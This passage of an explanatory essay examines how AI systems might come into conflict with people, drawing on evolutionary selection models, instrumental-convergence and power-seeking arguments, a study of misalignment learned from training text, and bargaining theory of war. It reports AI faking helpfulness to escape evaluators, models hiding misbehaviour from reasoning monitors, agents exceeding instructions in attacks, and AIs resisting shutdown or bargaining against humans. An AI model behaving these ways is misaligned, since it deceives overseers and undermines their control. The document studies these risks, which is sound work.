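Selection can favour some helpfulness but still not enough for humans to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful activity raises the growth rate of the human population, that unhelpful activity lowers it, and that both effects become stronger as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If AI's influence can grow without limit, the helpful share has to exceed

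*d* / (*b* + *d*)

where *b* is the benefit from a unit of helpful activity and *d* is the damage from a unit of unhelpful activity. If the two are equal, at least half of AI activity has to be helpful, but restoration alone can support at most 20% in the worked example. Even if the benefit is nine times the damage, the requirement is 10%, which takes a targeting accuracy of about 91.5%. At 90% accuracy the helpful share is only 8%. If the AI population can also outgrow people without their help, humans eventually die out, although some of the AI systems are still working for them.

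The damage is an assumption of the model. An AI that puts all its resources into replicating itself might use up land and electricity that people need, as Mohseni and the HUN-REN Centre fear, or it might do little harm. If its influence levelled off early enough, people would survive even without help from any system.

In the model, complete dependence protects people from extinction. If AI can't repair itself at all, it gets fewer repairs as the human population shrinks. The next few failures then reduce the AI population, and the human population recovers. Butler was right to that extent, but the protection comes from the collapse of the AI population rather than from kindness, and many people could die first.

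When AI can partly repair itself and human repair capacity grows with the human population, the result may depend on luck. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations that began with few AI systems and too little helpfulness. People did well at first, and as their numbers grew, their help became more valuable and helpfulness rose. Meanwhile, the AI population grew and did more damage. Helpfulness reached the required level within ten human generations in 52% of the runs. One successful run had five shared failures during the first human generation. An unsuccessful run with the same starting conditions had only one, so AI multiplied too quickly. Early AI failures can therefore benefit people in the long run by giving helpfulness more time to rise.

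### Penalties, and what happens when they end

While people still decide which systems run, they can penalise unhelpful systems as well as offer repairs and rewards. Suppose that evaluators misjudge 10% of helpful systems and 10% of unhelpful ones, and that any system they judge unhelpful replicates less. Helping lowers a system's replication by 10%, as before. A system can also fake helpfulness, which lowers its replication by 15%, or copy itself onto computers that people don't control, which lowers it by 20%.

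With a penalty of 10%, systems that ignore people still grow fastest. With a penalty of 30%, genuinely helpful systems grow fastest, at 87.3% of their maximum rate, compared with 85% for systems that fake helpfulness. When the penalty rises to 90%, helpful systems fall to 81.9%, while fakers stay at 85%. Helpful systems have the advantage only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Above that range, faking does better because evaluators misjudge and penalise some helpful systems but never catch the fakers.

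More accurate evaluation solves this better than leniency would. If evaluators made mistakes in 5% of cases instead of 10%, no penalty would be too harsh. But penalties of any size would fail if faking took fewer resources than helping. In the model, evaluators never catch a faker. If they sometimes did, heavy penalties would be less likely to backfire.

Lo and Zhao cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) as evidence that something similar happens in training. Researchers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but hid it.

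Gains in helpfulness made under human control can also fade once that control ends, because selection then depends on the remaining incentives. Suppose that people help all systems at random after that, that being fully helpful reduces a lineage's reproduction by 5% per AI generation, and that there are 50 AI generations in a human generation. Within one human generation, a fully helpful lineage would shrink to about a thirteenth of its former size relative to an unhelpful rival.

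If people keep targeting their repairs, the decline is slower but may be harder to notice. In three sets of simulations, the average helpful share was still at least 87% during the first human generation after control ended. It was falling towards 48%, 38% and 20% respectively, and typically took between 12 and 45 human generations to get close. In the 20% case, people needed a third of AI activity to be helpful, so the decline would end in disaster even though nearly all the AI they could see in the first generation was helping them.

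Control may also weaken gradually, because it requires people who can manage without AI. Lo and Zhao treat that independence as another kind of insurance. If AI had a 3% chance of failing badly in each human generation, and independence reduced people's own growth by 30%, selection would leave only a tenth of human activity independent. As AI becomes more reliable, people have less reason to keep skills they might need to restrain it.

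### Which assumptions drive the results?

The results depend heavily on copies in the same lineage acting independently, so that some help and others don't. This is a reasonable assumption for copies that different customers run for different purposes, but less so for a large group working together, like the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Lo and Zhao also consider the opposite extreme, in which all copies of a lineage do the same thing in each generation. A few helpful members then can't protect the lineage, and selection favours either full helpfulness or none. In the worked example with no self-repair, people would need a targeting accuracy of about 99.4%, instead of 85.5%, for selection to favour any helpfulness. With perfect targeting, self-repair at 0.6% of human capacity would be enough to eliminate helpfulness.

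The other weak point is the failure rate. Nobody has a record of failures severe enough to wipe out every copy that humans don't restore, so 0.02 is only an illustration. To see how much such numbers matter, Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of them from wide ranges and checked how often selection favoured enough helpfulness for human survival. With no rewards and no self-repair, it did so in only 2.4% of cases. More frequent failures, more accurate targeting, a lower burden of helping or a smaller required share each raised this to between 5.5% and 20.1%, and all four together raised it to 99.7%. A reward worth 20% of normal output raised it to 36.4% by itself.

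As Lo and Zhao stress, these percentages aren't probabilities of human survival, because the ranges were guesses. They are more useful for comparing remedies, and rewards do well in that comparison. People can also decide on rewards, unlike the failure rate. Most of the results assume that AI adapts immediately to new incentives, but the simulations of life after control show that adaptation could take centuries.

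### Do parasites spare their hosts?

Boudry doubts that feral AI would end the world, partly because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He adds that viruses often become less lethal over time. If feral AI lived off humans as a parasite does, it might likewise evolve to do less harm.

Selection favours whatever amount of harm lets a pathogen spread most. A strain that multiplies faster may kill its host sooner but infect more people first, so an intermediate level of harm often spreads the pathogen best. Biologists once believed that pathogens would generally evolve to be harmless, because a dead host can't spread an infection. *Death is overrated* describes how the work of Anderson and May changed their minds. According to *Virulence Evolution in Host Populations with Heterogeneous Immune Responses*, experiments never confirmed a universal trend towards harmlessness.

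The classic example of a virus becoming milder is myxoma, which Australia released in 1950 to control its rabbits. The original strain killed 99.8% of infected rabbits. Strains that killed between 60% and 95% soon replaced it, because their victims lived longer and infected more rabbits. But *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* reports that wild rabbits then evolved resistance, and that virus samples from the 1990s caused a highly lethal immune collapse in laboratory rabbits. Some of these samples killed faster than the original strain. *Do pathogens always evolve to be less virulent?* describes how smallpox also became deadlier over the centuries.

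Boudry's claim about extinction is better supported. As *Reservoir frogs* explains, a disease that kills most of its hosts usually runs out of new ones to infect before the last of them die. Hosts lose this protection if the pathogen can survive elsewhere, such as in another species or in the environment. The chytrid fungus, which infects the skin of frogs and other amphibians, can survive in both. *Differential recruitment drives pathogen‐mediated competition between species in an amphibian chytridiomycosis system* reports that the fungus stays infectious outside its hosts for long periods and has contributed to the presumed extinction of at least 90 species.

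In *Rapid evolution of virulence leading to host extinction under host-parasite coevolution*, Rafaluk, Gildenhard and colleagues (2015) kept flour beetles with a parasite that releases its spores when it kills a beetle larva. In each generation, they put most of the old flour back, along with any spores in it. All 21 infected populations died out within five transfers. In an earlier experiment with the same two species, researchers collected spores from dead beetles at a fixed time, and the parasite became less deadly. In a mathematical model by Rafaluk and colleagues, spore survival in the environment was also critical to how virulence evolved.

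The extinctions had other causes besides evolution. The researchers added fresh spores with each new batch of flour, and spores built up to about a million per gram. The parasite had clearly become deadlier only in the populations that started with the fewest spores. The beetles also couldn't escape, since each population lived in a 50-millilitre tube.

Still, the pattern matches Lo and Zhao's result about self-repair. A parasite that needs living hosts at all times dies out if it loses them, and so would an AI population that needs constant human repair. Durable spores weaken that restraint. Self-repair could weaken it further, because the beetle parasite still needs beetles to multiply, while an AI that could run its own power stations and chip factories might not need people at all.

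Boudry's general record may also make parasites look safer than they are, because we can no longer count the hosts that parasites wiped out. A population can suffer terribly without going extinct. Even the milder myxoma strains killed most of the rabbits they infected.

### Could humans and AI merge?

The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg consider a different outcome, in which humans and AI become parts of a single evolutionary individual. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) summarises their proposal. Evolution has joined independent organisms before. Complex cells, for example, began when two kinds of microbe combined and one became the mitochondrion. In a similar merger, humans might provide reproduction and energy while AI handled information.

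In principle, the merger would solve the problem of targeting. If a person and an AI could reproduce only together, each would gain from the other's success, and neither would have to keep checking that the other was helping. The merger therefore requires more than close cooperation. Rainey (2023) argued in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* that children would have to inherit the relationship between humans and AI, which could happen if the parents' AI systems passed their algorithms to devices assigned to the children. Selection could then act on families of humans and AI together.

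Rainey and Hochberg see early signs of a merger in AI's influence on whom people meet, which jobs they get and how they learn, and in people's growing reliance on it for memory and decisions. These are signs of dependence, but they don't show that anyone inherits a particular AI. Inheritance within families also looks unlikely at present, because a child born today will use many generations of AI before having children, and the company that makes an AI can update it for millions of families at once. Rainey and Hochberg themselves consider it hard to predict whether such a transition would be adaptive, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025).

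Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes a potentially faster route through business. Companies compete but don't normally reproduce. If a company stored its routines, knowledge and training methods in an AI system, someone could copy that system to a new place, where it would recruit staff and run a similar company. Competition could then favour the combinations of AI and staff that produced the most new companies. Rainey expects such companies to select, train and keep people according to how well they follow the AI's routines.

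A merger might therefore reduce conflict without being good for people. Hochberg says it wouldn't necessarily be threatening, because in many earlier transitions the parts lost some autonomy but formed more complex and stable organisms. Rainey's later paper is less reassuring. Mitochondria lost most of their genes and came under the control of the cell's nucleus. Evolutionary theory doesn't guarantee that the lineage that starts a merger will control it, so humans could end up subordinate to AI, as mitochondria are to the nucleus.

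AI could also separate from humans instead of merging with them. Rainey compares this to the contagious cancers of dogs and Tasmanian devils, which began as an animal's own cells, escaped its control, and now spread between animals as independent lineages that harm their hosts. AI also began as a human product, and a common origin doesn't stop two lineages from developing opposed interests. Unlike mitochondria, employees of Rainey's AI-run companies could resign, if they had another way to make a living.

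## Could conflict arise without selection between AI systems?

The mechanisms described so far all depend on some AI systems being copied more than others. But the best-known argument for conflict between AI and people would apply even to a single AI system that nobody copied. Its central claim, known as instrumental convergence, is that capable agents with very different goals will have the same sub-goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources.

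### Omohundro's chess robot

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any advanced AI would protect itself, gather resources and guard its goals against change. He called these tendencies drives because they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) illustrates this with a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as it can against good players. The robot can't win any more games if someone unplugs it, so if it reasons well, it will try to prevent that, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. The argument requires a goal that lasts beyond the current game and enough foresight to see how being unplugged would affect that goal, but not the animal-like drives that Boudry thinks AI lacks.

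In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom combined this idea with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If both are right, we can't count on a highly intelligent AI to have kind goals, but we can predict some of the means it will use. Bostrom lists protecting itself, keeping its goals, improving its thinking and technology, and acquiring resources. An AI pursuing these things could come into conflict with people, who want many of the same resources and can switch machines off.

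### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) expressed part of this argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They studied agents that move between a finite number of states and get a reward in each. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing moves that earns as much reward as possible. Since nobody knows what rewards a future AI will pursue, they asked which moves would be optimal for most reward functions.

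A small example has two stages:

- Accept shutdown: the agent is off for good.
- Stay on: the agent then chooses where to spend the rest of its time.
  - Room A
  - Room B

Suppose the agent cares only about which of the three end states it reaches, and values them at 3, 2 and 1 in some order. There are six possible orders.

| Off | Room A | Room B | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Accept shutdown |
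| 3 | 1 | 2 | Accept shutdown |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |

Staying on is the best first move in four cases out of six. With nine rooms instead of two, it would be best in nine cases out of ten.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state, roughly, as the reward an agent could earn from that state, averaged over many possible goals. Suppose each end state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. Being switched off then yields 1/2 on average. An agent that stays on can choose the better of two rooms, which yields 2/3 on average, so staying on gives it more power.

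The proof starts with any goal that makes shutdown best and swaps the rewards for being off and being in room A, which produces a goal that makes staying on best. Each goal that favours shutdown can therefore be matched with a different one that favours staying on. The goals that favour room B also favour staying on, so more goals favour staying on than shutdown. "Most" here means most of the ways of rearranging a given set of rewards among the states, and the result holds for any set of rewards. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a move that gets the player killed leads to a single final screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

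These results depend on strong assumptions. The agent acts optimally and can fully observe its state, but trained systems are rarely optimal at complicated tasks. The result about shutdown also assumes that the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. An agent that maximises only its next reward has no reason to prefer the move with more options. Turner and colleagues also acknowledge that developers don't pick goals at random. They expect their main conclusions to hold more widely, but they only conjecture that optimal agents will tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

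Gaining more power can also be the worse choice for an agent's goal. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes a case in which one move gives the agent more power than another (3/4 compared with 2/3) but is better for only a third of goals.

### Would an AI with random goals seek power?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are random, and asks what it would then do. He points out that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their goals, but few try to become billionaires, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, an AI that only wanted to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to amass wealth first.

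Gallow finds that an AI with random desires is equally likely to favour either option in a single choice between two, whatever the options are. When choices follow one another, he finds that the AI is somewhat more likely to keep its current desires and to choose paths that offer more choices later. This partly agrees with Turner and colleagues, but he argues that a bias towards more choices isn't a bias towards survival.

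His example is an AI that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which kills it one time in six. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. If the game can last ten rounds, the AI has eleven possible plans, and ten of them begin by pulling the trigger. An AI that was equally likely to follow any of these plans would probably start by risking its life.

The example also shows how odd random desires are. They cover every detail of what happens, so the AI is as likely to enjoy roulette for its own sake as to dislike it. Developers, however, train AI to finish tasks, and being destroyed would interfere with nearly all of them. Gallow accepts that training might make an AI's desires more predictable, and concludes that we need evidence about what future systems will want. He considers the bias towards keeping one's desires the most plausible item on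 Bostrom's list, but *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, questions whether power-seeking by AI systems would lead to catastrophe. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things. To predict a catastrophe, one would have to show that AI systems would want power so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it, not just that they would find it useful.

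Thorstad also uses the theorem's method to argue against it. He replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland contained 98 end states and the agent's only alternatives were the two rooms, Dreamland would be best for 98% of goals. If counting states were a good guide to what AI will do, we could therefore make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. It is much more plausible that counting states is a poor guide, because the number of states depends on how finely someone describes the world.

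This is a serious problem for using the theorem as a forecast. It weakens Omohundro's argument less, because that argument doesn't depend on counting goals. The chess robot would avoid Dreamland because it couldn't win any games there, which is also why it avoids being unplugged.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of instrumental convergence. He treats power as the range of outcomes, or probabilities of outcomes, that an agent can bring about. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose one option over another if the first lets it do everything the second does and more. But many options can't be ranked this way.

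Which kind of power is more useful to an agent depends on its goals. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and the agent can either veto one, leaving the other three equally likely, or raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that would be happy with any outcome but one should use the veto, which makes it certain to be happy, while the other option gives it at best a 5/6 chance. An agent that wants only one outcome should raise that outcome's probability, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3.

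This difficulty largely disappears if an AI could gain almost absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome. Nearly every goal is easier to achieve with that much power, so an AI might make large sacrifices and take large risks to gain it. Tarsney thinks we can infer much less from instrumental convergence about a world with many powerful rivals, where seizing power is dangerous. He adds that one agent's power needn't reduce another's. If a group of friends ordering a pizza would all go along with anyone's suggestion, each of them has complete power over the toppings. Agents that want different things and won't give way are more likely to have to compete for power.

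*The Veto Variable* argues from what any persistent agent would need, so its argument does not depend on random goals. However, it concedes that identifying an incentive without knowing its size is not enough to make a prediction.

The argument in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) doesn't require goals to be random either. They argue that training rewards behaviour, so an AI may end up with strange goals that happened to produce good behaviour during training. Evolution similarly gave people a taste for sweet food because sugar provides energy, and people then invented sweeteners without calories. They think hardly any of the goals an AI might acquire this way would be best served by a world full of healthy people, who use resources and could build a rival AI.

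Thorstad doubts that the goals would be so strange. Most known examples of AI learning the wrong goal involve simple systems, such as an agent that learned to collect keys instead of using them to open chests. Language models understand much more about what people want. When he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it answered no and gave sensible reasons.

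An AI can understand what people want without wanting it too, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 knew they were going beyond their instructions and carried on. This supports the argument, though it doesn't show that training produces goals as alien as Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

### Can AI learn to seek power from stories?

An AI might also seek power without reasoning that power is useful, because it has learned that AI behaves this way. Language models' training text includes science fiction about rebellious machines and research papers about AI that deceives its makers. A model playing the part of an AI assistant may draw on these descriptions, much as some models in Masumori and Ikegami's simulation seemed to act out a familiar story.

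In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this idea, which they call self-fulfilling misalignment. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. The first learned from ordinary text, mostly from the web. For the second, they removed most material about AI, along with unflattering portrayals of other non-human minds, which together made up about 9% of the main training data. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, such as news articles and film plots, about AI systems facing high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

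The researchers then asked the models 4,174 questions. Each had an aligned answer and a misaligned answer that would help with many different goals, for example by avoiding shutdown. The invented documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 of the questions but not in the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned answer.

| Training text | Scenarios in the invented documents | Other scenarios |
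|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI material removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The model with the bad examples chose the misaligned answer about half the time, as often as it would have by guessing, and the extra documents made no difference in scenarios they didn't cover. The fall from 45% to 31% when the researchers removed AI material is better evidence that ordinary writing about AI does some harm. The good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to new scenarios.

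Developers normally train a model further before release to make it helpful and safe. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training and then instructed them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned answer in 34% of the covered scenarios, compared with 9% for the model given good examples. The model given bad examples now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that further training may correct bad behaviour more easily if the model's earlier training included many examples of it.

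These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, so the study measured their predictions of what an AI assistant would do more than what they would do themselves if they had something to gain. It is also unclear how much the stories would matter after intensive reinforcement learning on difficult tasks. But the results are evidence against treating an AI's goals as random, because a small amount of well-chosen text shifted the models' answers in the intended direction.

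### What would happen if competition stopped?

Selection, instrumental convergence and imitation could all produce an AI that resists shutdown, but they lead to different predictions about what would help.

| Change | If selection is the cause | If instrumental convergence is the cause | If imitation is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition between systems stops | Resistance stops spreading, but remains where it is already common | Little change | Little change |
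| Only one developer remains | Less pressure, though the developer still selects in training | Possibly more resistance, with fewer rivals to restrain the AI | Little change, but models may all share the same habits |
| Training text shows AI behaving well | Improvement at first, which competition may undo | Little change in agents that can work out the advantages of power | Large improvement |

The accounts differ most over the prospect of a single developer. A government might merge all its AI companies to end the race between them. This would remove much of the pressure that worries Hendrycks, and the merged company could take more time over testing. But if Tarsney is right, instrumental convergence is most informative about an AI with no strong rivals, so the merger could increase one danger while reducing another.

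Experiments could help tell the causes apart. Researchers could remove stories about AI from a model's training text, then train it on long tasks with no other agents to compete against. If the model began to resist shutdown as it got better at planning, imitation would be an unlikely explanation. The researchers would also have to check that they hadn't directly rewarded resistance, since that would be selection in training.

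To test why an agent resists shutdown, researchers could tell it that an equally capable replacement will finish its task. If the agent believed them and was resisting only to finish the task, it would have no reason to keep resisting. An agent that was acting out a familiar story might resist anyway.

To test for selection between systems, researchers would need to follow lineages over time. If systems that resist shutdown leave no more successors than others, selection between them isn't spreading the trait, even if it is becoming more common. A comparison group in which survival is random, like the one in Pilgrim and colleagues' markets, would help rule out chance.

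The break-ins of 2026 don't show whether conflict could arise without selection between AI systems. The agents may have worked out for themselves that an attack would help them, or rewards in training may have taught them to behave this way.

### How the causes can combine

Reasoning or imitation can produce a disposition that selection then spreads, and can also sustain one that selection acts against. Suppose that in each generation, 1% of the successors of ordinary AI systems pick up a habit of resisting shutdown from their training text and pass it on to all their successors. If developers notice the habit and give these systems 20% fewer successors, its share of the population will settle at 1% / 20%, or 5%. Better training text that reduced the 1% to 0.1% would bring this share down to 0.5%.

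But if systems with the habit leave more successors than systems without it, perhaps because they are harder to remove, they will eventually outnumber the others in either case. Better text would then only delay the outcome, unless it kept the habit from ever appearing. It might not be able to do that, because a capable system could work out for itself that staying on has advantages.

Selection in training can also strengthen power-seeking that began as reasoning about how to achieve a goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that gaining power often helps an agent do its task, so developers who penalise only the power-seeking they notice may end up rewarding power-seeking that is harder to notice. The paper also cites an experiment in which language models fine-tuned to maximise their score in games took the most power-seeking actions.

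In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) expect most real-world AI risks to have several causes. They note that competition can worsen misalignment by encouraging companies to release systems too soon. A company in a hurry might miss a habit that its model had picked up from science fiction. If customers then preferred that model because it was unusually persistent, the habit could spread to its successors. Ending the competition at that point would stop the habit from spreading further, but developers would still have to train it out of the systems that already had it.

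## If interests clash, will humans and AI fight or reach a settlement?

Selection, imitation and reasoning about power could each give AI systems interests that conflict with people's. Most conflicts of interest never turn into fights. Employers and unions, for example, regularly disagree about pay but usually sign a contract. Anyone who predicts a war between humans and AI therefore has to explain why the two sides wouldn't settle.

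Political scientists face the same puzzle with states. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, pointed out that because fighting always causes losses, both sides would do better to agree on the eventual outcome beforehand and skip the war. To explain a war, then, one has to show both that one side could gain by fighting and why no deal would have given it more.

### The range of acceptable deals

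Suppose humans and an AI are dividing resources worth 1 in total. If they fight, the AI wins everything with probability 0.6, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. Fighting is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to the AI and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to humans. Any split that gives the AI between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than fighting.

In general, if *p* is the AI's chance of winning and the war would cost the AI *c*_A and humans *c*_H, the acceptable shares for the AI run from

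*p* − *c*_A to *p* + *c*_H

The range of deals that both sides would prefer to war is as wide as their combined losses from fighting, so there is always some room for a deal, and more room when war is more destructive.

Fearon's result assumes that neither side enjoys gambling and that the parties can divide whatever they are arguing about. The second assumption is easier to meet than it looks, because money and side deals can make up for an uneven split. Fearon mentions Mafia families that used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Powell (2006) goes further and treats supposedly indivisible stakes as a problem of trust. Two princes can't both sit on one throne, but they could toss a coin for it if each trusted the other to accept losing. Humans and AI would probably argue mostly about computing power, energy and money, which are easy to divide.

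### When the two sides disagree about who would win

Now suppose the AI puts its chance of winning at 0.8, while humans put the AI's chance at 0.4. With the same costs, the AI expects 0.7 from a war and humans expect 0.5. These add up to 1.2, but there is only 1 to share, so no split satisfies both. This happens whenever the gap between the two estimates (here 0.4) is larger than the combined cost of fighting (here 0.2).

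Humans and an AI could tell each other how strong they are, but each side has a reason to exaggerate, and proving a claim can destroy the advantage. An AI that had found a way to shut down a power grid couldn't demonstrate it without prompting engineers to fix the flaw.

Agreement about the odds doesn't guarantee peace either. Suppose both sides know that the AI would win a war with probability 0.6, but humans don't know whether fighting would cost the AI 0.02 or 0.2, and think the two equally likely. Humans make one final offer. An offer of 0.58 is just enough for the AI to accept in either case, and leaves humans 0.42. The AI accepts an offer of 0.40 only if its costs are high. With that offer, humans have an even chance of keeping 0.60 or getting a war worth 0.30 to them, an average of 0.45. The tougher offer is therefore better for humans on average, despite the risk of war. Asking the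 AI about its costs wouldn't help, because it would say they were low regardless. Fearon proves, for a similar game, that talk alone changes neither the offer nor the risk of war.

### A promise the AI can't bind itself to keep

War can also break out when both sides know everything relevant. Suppose there are two equal periods, each with resources worth 1 to divide. The AI's chance of winning a war is 0.3 in the first period and 0.9 in the second. A war in the first period decides who gets the resources in both periods and reduces each side's payoff by 0.1.

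If humans fight now, they expect 2 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3. If they wait, they can get at most everything, or 1, in the first period. In the second period the AI could expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from a war, so it won't accept less, and humans get at most 0.2. Waiting therefore gives humans at most 1.2, which is less than 1.3, so they fight.

An early war leaves both sides worse off than a lasting settlement would. The AI expects only 2 × 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.5 from the war. If humans took 0.7 in each period and the AI took 0.3, humans would have 1.4 and the AI 0.6. But once the AI is strong, it has no reason to settle for 0.3 when it could fight for 0.8. It can promise to accept 0.3, and may even mean it, but nobody can enforce the promise.

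Fearon stresses that the declining side in such cases fears the peace it will later have to accept, rather than an attack by its rival. Even if the humans in this example expected no fighting in the second period, they would still prefer to fight in the first.

Limits on growth can solve the problem. If the AI's chance of winning a later war were 0.7 instead of 0.9, waiting could give humans as much as 1.4, and a deal would be possible. The AI would also gain, because the deal could give it up to 0.7 instead of the 0.5 it expects from an early war. A rising power can therefore have good reason to limit its own growth, provided that others can verify it. But an early war becomes more tempting the less destructive it is, and for humans it might mean switching off some servers.

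### Why peace may be harder with AI

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies Fearon's model to AI systems that have different goals from ours, can reason strategically and are roughly as powerful as humanity. He leaves out far stronger systems because they would have no need to bargain with us. Goldstein thinks we shouldn't presume that most disputes with AI will end without war, as most disputes between states do.

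An AI's strength is hard to judge. A score on a multiple-choice test doesn't translate into a chance of winning a war, and neither side could learn from earlier wars between humans and AI because there haven't been any. Some familiar weapons, such as germs, wouldn't affect software, and AI systems can behave unexpectedly outside the conditions in which developers tested them.

This mainly shows that the outcome would be uncertain, which isn't enough to cause a war. If both sides admit they don't know who would win, they don't disagree about the odds, and if they dislike risk, the uncertainty gives them more reason to settle. Goldstein anticipates this reply and adds reasons why the two sides' estimates might differ. AI may interpret evidence differently from people, both sides can bluff more easily when nobody can check their claims, and people used to thinking of AI as a tool may not believe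 that it could win or that it is something to bargain with.

Human overconfidence is probably the most serious of these, because it requires no special assumptions about AI. Fearon said he didn't know of any clear case in which leaders took an opponent's stubbornness as a sign that their own chances of winning were lower. If leaders rarely draw this conclusion when facing other people, they may not draw it when facing AI.

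Goldstein's argument about shifts in power is stronger. AI improves fairly predictably as developers add data and computing power, but it sometimes acquires an ability suddenly, and it may increasingly speed up its own development. Sudden jumps are more dangerous than steady growth because when power shifts slowly, the rising side can compensate the other side for each small loss with a concession today. If power shifts all at once, as in the two-period example, even conceding everything available today may not be enough.

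Some bargains would shift power between the two sides. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to extract more concessions. This led to a war that, in Fearon's view, both sides clearly wanted to avoid. An AI would face the same problem with an off switch, because accepting one would weaken its position in every later negotiation. People would face a similar problem in granting AI a limited right to improve itself.

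Goldstein thinks that if a war started, it would be hard to limit. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies restrain themselves by converging on conspicuous lines that both can recognise without discussion, such as a coastline or the distinction between gas and other weapons. These lines work best when each side has something similar to lose. An AI might have no civilians, cities or territory that humans could spare in return for the AI sparing theirs, and its data centres might be in the middle of human cities.

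Goldstein recommends measuring AI capabilities better, capping their growth and encouraging trade. More unusually, he suggests giving AI its own territory, perhaps Antarctica, so that both sides have a border to respect. The border might keep a war limited. But the territory might also give scattered AI systems a base and a common cause, which would work against his separate advice to make it harder for them to organise.

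A reader of Goldstein's online introduction to the paper objected that people may be no more able to negotiate with AI than with a hurricane. That could be true of an AI vastly more powerful than people, but it is less convincing for the systems Goldstein considers, which can discuss terms. The harder problem is knowing whether what they say in a negotiation predicts what they will do afterwards.

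### When the party to the bargain changes

Fearon assumes that states' preferences stay the same and that each state knows what the other wants. Selection undermines this assumption because it can change which preferences are common in a population. Suppose people reach an agreement with a population of AI systems, 99% of which would keep it. If the other 1% break it whenever that is profitable, and so gain 20% more copies per generation than the rest, they will be in the majority after 26 generations, like the assistants that spent money without asking. This would happen even if the systems that made the promise never broke it.

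A new AI model may not keep its predecessor's promises. States have a similar problem when governments change, but a new government usually inherits the old one's courts, diplomats and debts, whereas a new model may inherit very little that ties it to those promises. People who foresee this have one more reason to act while they are still strong. The AI faces the same kind of risk, because the next chief executive of the company it bargained with may not feel bound by the deal.

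Selection could also favour agreements. If people traded only with lineages that had kept their word, and held a whole lineage responsible for what any copy did, keeping promises would help a system spread. This is another example of Lo and Zhao's targeting, and it would fail in the same ways if people couldn't tell which lineages were trustworthy or if AI no longer needed to trade with people.

### Would a misaligned AI rather trade?

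Goldstein's paper grew partly out of an online exchange between Matthew Barnett and Wei Dai. Barnett works at Mechanize, a startup that builds training environments for AI. He thinks an AI with goals unlike ours would be more likely to negotiate than to fight. War is wasteful, and rational parties fight only if they misjudge each other's strength, can't commit to a deal or can't divide what they want. Barnett sees no good reason to expect any of these problems between humans and advanced AI. If transformative AI arrives this century, he puts the chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at around 5%.

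He seems right about indivisible goods. A strong enough AI might also settle doubts about its strength by demonstrating it, though a convincing demonstration could do a lot of damage. The claim about commitment is the weakest, because an AI whose power keeps growing loses less each year by breaking an old agreement, as in the two-period example.

Even if Barnett is right that there would be a settlement, it might be a bad one for people. Suppose the AI has a 99% chance of winning a war and would lose only 0.1% of the total by fighting. It won't accept less than 98.9%, so humans can get at most 1.1%. The bargaining model still predicts peace, but on terms close to surrender. Mohseni's bargaining model has the same limitation.

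Whether 1.1% is enough depends on what it is a share of. If AI made the economy a thousand times larger, 1.1% of it would be eleven times everything people have now, but 1.1% of today's economy would be catastrophically little. Even if everyone lived as densely as people do in Bangladesh, at about 1,300 per square kilometre, humanity would need more than 4% of the world's land, and farming currently uses about a third of the world's land. An AI trying to expand quickly might value land and energy most in the early years, before there was much wealth to share.

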